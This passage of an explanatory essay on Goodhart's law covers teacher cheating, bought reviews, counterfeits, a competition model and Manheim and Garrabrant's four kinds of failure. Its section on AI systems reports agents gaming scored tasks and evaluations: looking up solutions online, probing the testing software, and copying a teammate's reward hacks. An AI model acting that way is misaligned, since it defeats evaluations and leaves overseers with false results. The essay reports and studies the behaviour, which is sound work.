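The argument depends most on its third step, where John and colleagues say only that acts which serve the measure alone "often seem to be cheaper". They expect such acts to be more common in complicated systems, which offer more ways to produce the measure, but they admit that nobody has tested this rigorously. The step may not hold in a well-supervised exam, where a pupil may find no easier way to get the answers right than to learn the material.

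The fourth step is the claim that a pressure exists, and John and colleagues expect the measure to fail only where nothing holds that pressure back. Even then, they usually mean a partial failure. This claim is more believable than the one-line version but harder to refute, because whenever a measure stays accurate, a defender can say that something must be holding the pressure back.

A fair test of the argument changes one step and leaves the others alone. Chicago raised the stakes of its tests in 1996 while teachers still handled the answer sheets, and cheating roughly doubled in weak classes. New York stopped schools from marking their own pupils' exams while a pass remained just as valuable, and the inflated scores disappeared. Both results fit the argument. The New York bonus trial fits less well, because schools that could earn bonuses inflated slightly fewer scores than the others.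 A larger reward doesn't always add to the pressure, at least where teachers already have another reason to inflate scores.

John and colleagues also describe how pressure from a higher level can limit these failures. If a company pays its sales staff for the number of calls they make, the staff may keep calls short and sell less. The company then loses money, and either its managers change the scheme or it eventually goes bankrupt. They contrast this with a story, probably invented, about a Soviet factory that made millions of flimsy nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, and one enormous nail when they rewarded weight. Unlike the company, the factory did not depend on customers who could refuse to buy.

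A school district is more like the Soviet factory than the company, because most families cannot easily take their children elsewhere and may not discover for years that the scores were false. Amazon is somewhere in between. Shoppers can leave if they notice that ratings have become useless, but a site with somewhat inflated ratings can still sell a great deal.

### Objections about costs and shared goals

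The article appeared with 20 commentaries by other researchers, one of which argued that two of the article's animal examples are not failures. In one example, 18 newborn opossums reached their mother's pouch and competed for 13 teats. John and colleagues treat the race as the mother's test of her young. Newborn opossums have unusually strong forearms, and a weak newborn that puts its growth into its forearms can beat a healthier one. The other example is "runaway" selection, in which peacocks keep their long tails because peahens who prefer them have sons that other peahens also prefer.

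The commentary proposed warning colours as a better example, because they show how much a sign's failure depends on what those involved stand to lose. This correction is useful because the four steps predict that a rewarded measure will become less reliable, but not by how much. The number of edible insects that can share a foul-tasting insect's stripes and still be avoided depends on what a bird loses by eating the wrong one. Similarly, the number of sellers who buy reviews depends on the price of a review, the chance of detection and the penalty. Without those figures, the general argument cannot show whether a measure is slightly inflated or worthless.

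Another commentary pointed out that everyday rules of thumb use proxies without failing in this way. The suggested reason is that everyone involved wants the same thing. If a teacher uses a weekly quiz only to decide what to explain again, neither she nor her pupils gain from a false result, and the quiz can stay accurate for years.

This objection seems right. The four steps should also include the condition that the people who produce the measure want something different from those who rely on it. John and colleagues come close to this condition when they recommend encouraging staff to care about the goal itself. But officials cannot tell from a test's stated purpose whether everyone shares the goal. Some Chicago teachers were cheating in the 1980s, long before the district used the exam to put schools on probation.

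### What competition adds

In the Hanoi story, each resident decides to cheat. Braganza built a computer model in which a measure can go wrong even if no competitor decides to cheat.

Each competitor in the model has some talent, a level of effort and a *practice*, a habitual way of working that leans either towards the measure or towards the goal. Braganza draws the measure and the goal as two directions with an angle *a* between them. The quality of the measure is then

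i = cos(a),

which is the amount of the goal that one unit of work produces when it aims only at the measure. At 0 degrees the measure is perfect. At 60 degrees i is 0.5, so chasing the measure still does half as much good as pursuing the goal directly, which might be true of some exam practice. At 90 degrees it does no good, and beyond that it does harm. An altered answer sheet that hides a child's need for help belongs in the last group.

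In each round of the model, competitors look at how the others are scoring and decide how hard to work. Then copies of the winners, with small random changes to their practice, replace some of the lowest scorers. In the main version, competitors choose their effort but mostly inherit their practice, as a new employee learns how a company does things.

A simplified example shows how this can push out honest competitors. Suppose that 10 of 100 sellers buy reviews, and that the 20 sellers with the lowest ratings close each year. All 20 are honest, because bought reviews keep the dishonest sellers out of the bottom 20. Twenty newcomers replace them, each copying a surviving seller chosen at random. The number of sellers who buy reviews rises to an average of 12.5 after one year, 15.6 after two and about 60 after eight, even though no seller has changed from honest to dishonest. The example leaves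 out detection and angry customers, either of which could slow or reverse the trend.

Similarly, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) noted in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that a teacher who does not cheat may lose her job when her pupils' scores seem to fall. If the previous teacher inflated their scores by altering their answers, honest scores the next year look like the result of bad teaching.

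Competitors who survive may also feel pressure to do the same. In Braganza's model, they care about both the goal and keeping their place, which depends on their rank. If rivals inflate their scores, an honest competitor falls behind even though its own work is no worse than before. Corruption settles at a level that depends on how good the measure is and how much people care about doing the job properly. Fiercer competition mainly affects how quickly the system reaches that level. In the model, competition also encourages effort and selects talented people, although effort is highest when competition is moderate.

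This mechanism works only when the reward depends on beating others. A seller who buys a higher place in Amazon's search results pushes another seller down, and a Romanian pupil who bribed an examiner could take a university place from another applicant. But Chicago's probation rule compared each school with a fixed standard, so cheating at one school did not directly threaten the others. The model therefore explains less about what happened in Chicago.

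There is also little direct evidence that honest competitors leave. Braganza's simulation shows that this could happen and what it would require, but it cannot show how many honest sellers have closed.

### Four kinds of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where pursuing a measure breaks its statistical link with the goal. They call whoever pursues the goal the *regulator*, which could be a school board, a state or a shopper. They distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect by how the link breaks.

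*Regressional* failure happens because anyone who selects high scores also selects good luck. The simplest model is

M = G + noise,

where M is the measure and G the goal. Suppose that a district ranks 1,000 honest teachers by how far they raise test scores. Their real effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, and luck adds another 4, so the measured effects have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. On average, only 3²/5², or 36 percent, of a teacher's distance from the average is real. The top tenth will measure about 8.8 points above average, of which about 3.2 are real. The next year, with fresh luck, the same teachers will measure about 3.2 points above average. Luck can therefore mimic the sharp rise and fall that Jacob and Levitt looked for in Chicago.

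*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking a basketball team by height alone, and describes it as apparently the easiest kind of failure to overcome. A district that knows the figures can multiply each result by 0.36 to avoid expecting too much. It will still choose the same teachers, who are better than the rest. This is a poor example of a measure that stops being good, because nobody has reacted to the measure and it is as informative as before.

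*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that when a measure includes luck and other errors, pushing harder on it can be useless or harmful, depending on how common very large errors are. Cheating is one source of large errors. In the table, 10 average teachers out of 1,000 add 20 points to their results by altering answers, and the district gives a prize to every teacher whose results are above a certain level.

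| Bar for the prize, in points above average | Winners | Winners who cheated | Winners' average real effect | The same if nobody cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 167 | 10 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 32 | 10 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 15 | 10 | 8 | 1.3 | 5.9 |

When the bar is low, the cheats hardly matter. Raising it from 5 to 10 still improves the group of winners, but raising it to 15 leaves mostly cheats. The scores of the other 990 teachers are as accurate as before, so a measure that is bad for choosing the very best can still be good for most purposes.

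*Extremal* failure happens when the link between a measure and what it is meant to track holds in the ordinary range but breaks down outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Exam practice may fail in the same way. The first few sessions help pupils show what they know, so their scores become higher and more accurate. After several months of drill, scores may still be rising while pupils learn little else.

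In *causal* failure, the regulator's action changes the link between the measure and the goal. If a company uses a map of wind speeds to place windmills, the windmills themselves may slow the wind. In schools, results on two tests may agree partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in that skill, the pupils differ less in it, and results on one test predict results on the other less well.

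*Adversarial* failure involves another party whose goals differ from the regulator's. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two types. In *adversarial misalignment*, the other party already has its own aim and exploits the regulator's reliance on the measure. In the *cobra effect*, the regulator creates the motive by offering a reward. The name comes from a story about colonial India, where people supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones, much as residents of Hanoi bred rats.

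Unlike the other three, the fourth kind describes who breaks the link rather than how it breaks. An adversary can use any of the other three mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that the kinds often occur together.

### AI systems that cheat on scored tasks

Manheim and Garrabrant wrote partly about artificial intelligence, where cheating is now common enough to measure. Gray Swan, an AI security company, gives AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and records how often they cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports cheating in 0.8 percent of runs by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The highest rate was 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) set models hacking exercises with strict rules, and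 every model sometimes tried to cheat, for example by looking up solutions online or probing the software that ran the test (AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). Four years earlier, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) had described its models as too weak to manipulate a measure deliberately.

AI cheating most resembles human cheating in how it spreads. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, found that 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, although they rarely cheated when working alone. But most also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, whereas a teacher who saw a colleague lose her job for cheating would probably hesitate. An AI model has no salary or licence to lose. Its developers reward results during training, and a shortcut that earns the reward can become a habit,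 much as the winners' practices spread in Braganza's model. AISI found no clear relation between a model's ability and its attempts to cheat, and concluded that training matters a great deal. When asked about their own cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

### Sorting the cases

| Case | Kind of failure | What breaks the link |
|---|---|---|
| An honest teacher's lucky year | Regressional | Chance |
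| Months of exam drill | Extremal, as part of a cobra effect | Teachers respond to the reward within the rules |
| Altered answer sheets in Chicago and Atlanta | Adversarial, mainly a cobra effect | Rewards and threats give staff a motive |
| Lenient marking in New York | Adversarial misalignment | Teachers want their pupils to graduate |
| Bought reviews | Adversarial misalignment | Sellers want sales, whatever shoppers rely on |
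| Deceptive counterfeits | Adversarial misalignment | Outsiders copy a mark that buyers trust |
| Careless copying of answers in southern Italy | None of the four | Teachers want to save time |

The Italian case shows that scores can be too high without any Goodhart effect. The teachers would have saved as much time if their carelessness had lowered the scores. Since nobody was trying to raise the scores, changing the rewards would not have addressed the cause.

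Although bought reviews could arguably be a cobra effect, because Amazon's search results favour products that sell and rate well, online ratings changed sellers' methods more than their motive. Sellers wanted customers long before online ratings existed, and they had reason to influence shop assistants or magazines when shoppers relied on those. The Atlanta teachers, by contrast, had little reason to correct answer sheets over a weekend until the district set its targets.

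New York's lenient marking is harder to classify. The teachers gained nothing obvious, and most of them probably thought they were helping. They still count as adversaries in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, though the word sounds unfair, because the term requires only a difference in goals. The state wanted a diploma to show that pupils had reached a standard, while teachers wanted their own pupils to get one.

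The New York case fits adversarial failure better than causal failure, though it could be called either. Manheim and Garrabrant class a teacher's changing of grades as causal failure if the teacher is the regulator and adversarial failure if she works under one. The New York case could be called causal because the state had delegated marking to its teachers, so they were acting on its behalf. But the inflation stopped when central marking removed the difference in goals between markers and the state, even though a pass was worth as much as before.

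Goodhart's law explains the New York case only if it is read broadly. Pupils needed a score of 65, and teachers inflated scores on their behalf. If the law applied only to people whose own pay or job depends on the measure, there should have been more inflation in schools with bonuses, but the trial found no such difference. Campbell's version fits better because it covers any indicator that people use to make decisions, whoever bears the consequences.

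Counterfeiting is a different problem because counterfeiters are outsiders. A school board sets test-score targets for its own teachers, but nobody made a shoe brand's mark a target for counterfeiters. They copy the mark because buyers trust it.

The general argument still applies to counterfeits if "reward" means anything that depends on the measure. Buyers pay more for shoes with a brand's mark, and copying the mark is cheaper than making good shoes. As copies spread, the mark becomes a weaker sign of quality, as the argument predicts. Signaling theory explains this in more detail, and also explains why the genuine maker has more reason than a counterfeiter to keep quality up. Goodhart's law doesn't explain that difference, or why counterfeits increased sales of some Chinese brands' best shoes.

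Goodhart's law fits non-deceptive counterfeits least well. Someone who knowingly buys a copied handbag wants the brand mark as part of the product, and only onlookers use it as a proxy for wealth. If enough people carry copies, onlookers will learn less from seeing the mark, which is a Goodhart effect even though every buyer got what she paid for.
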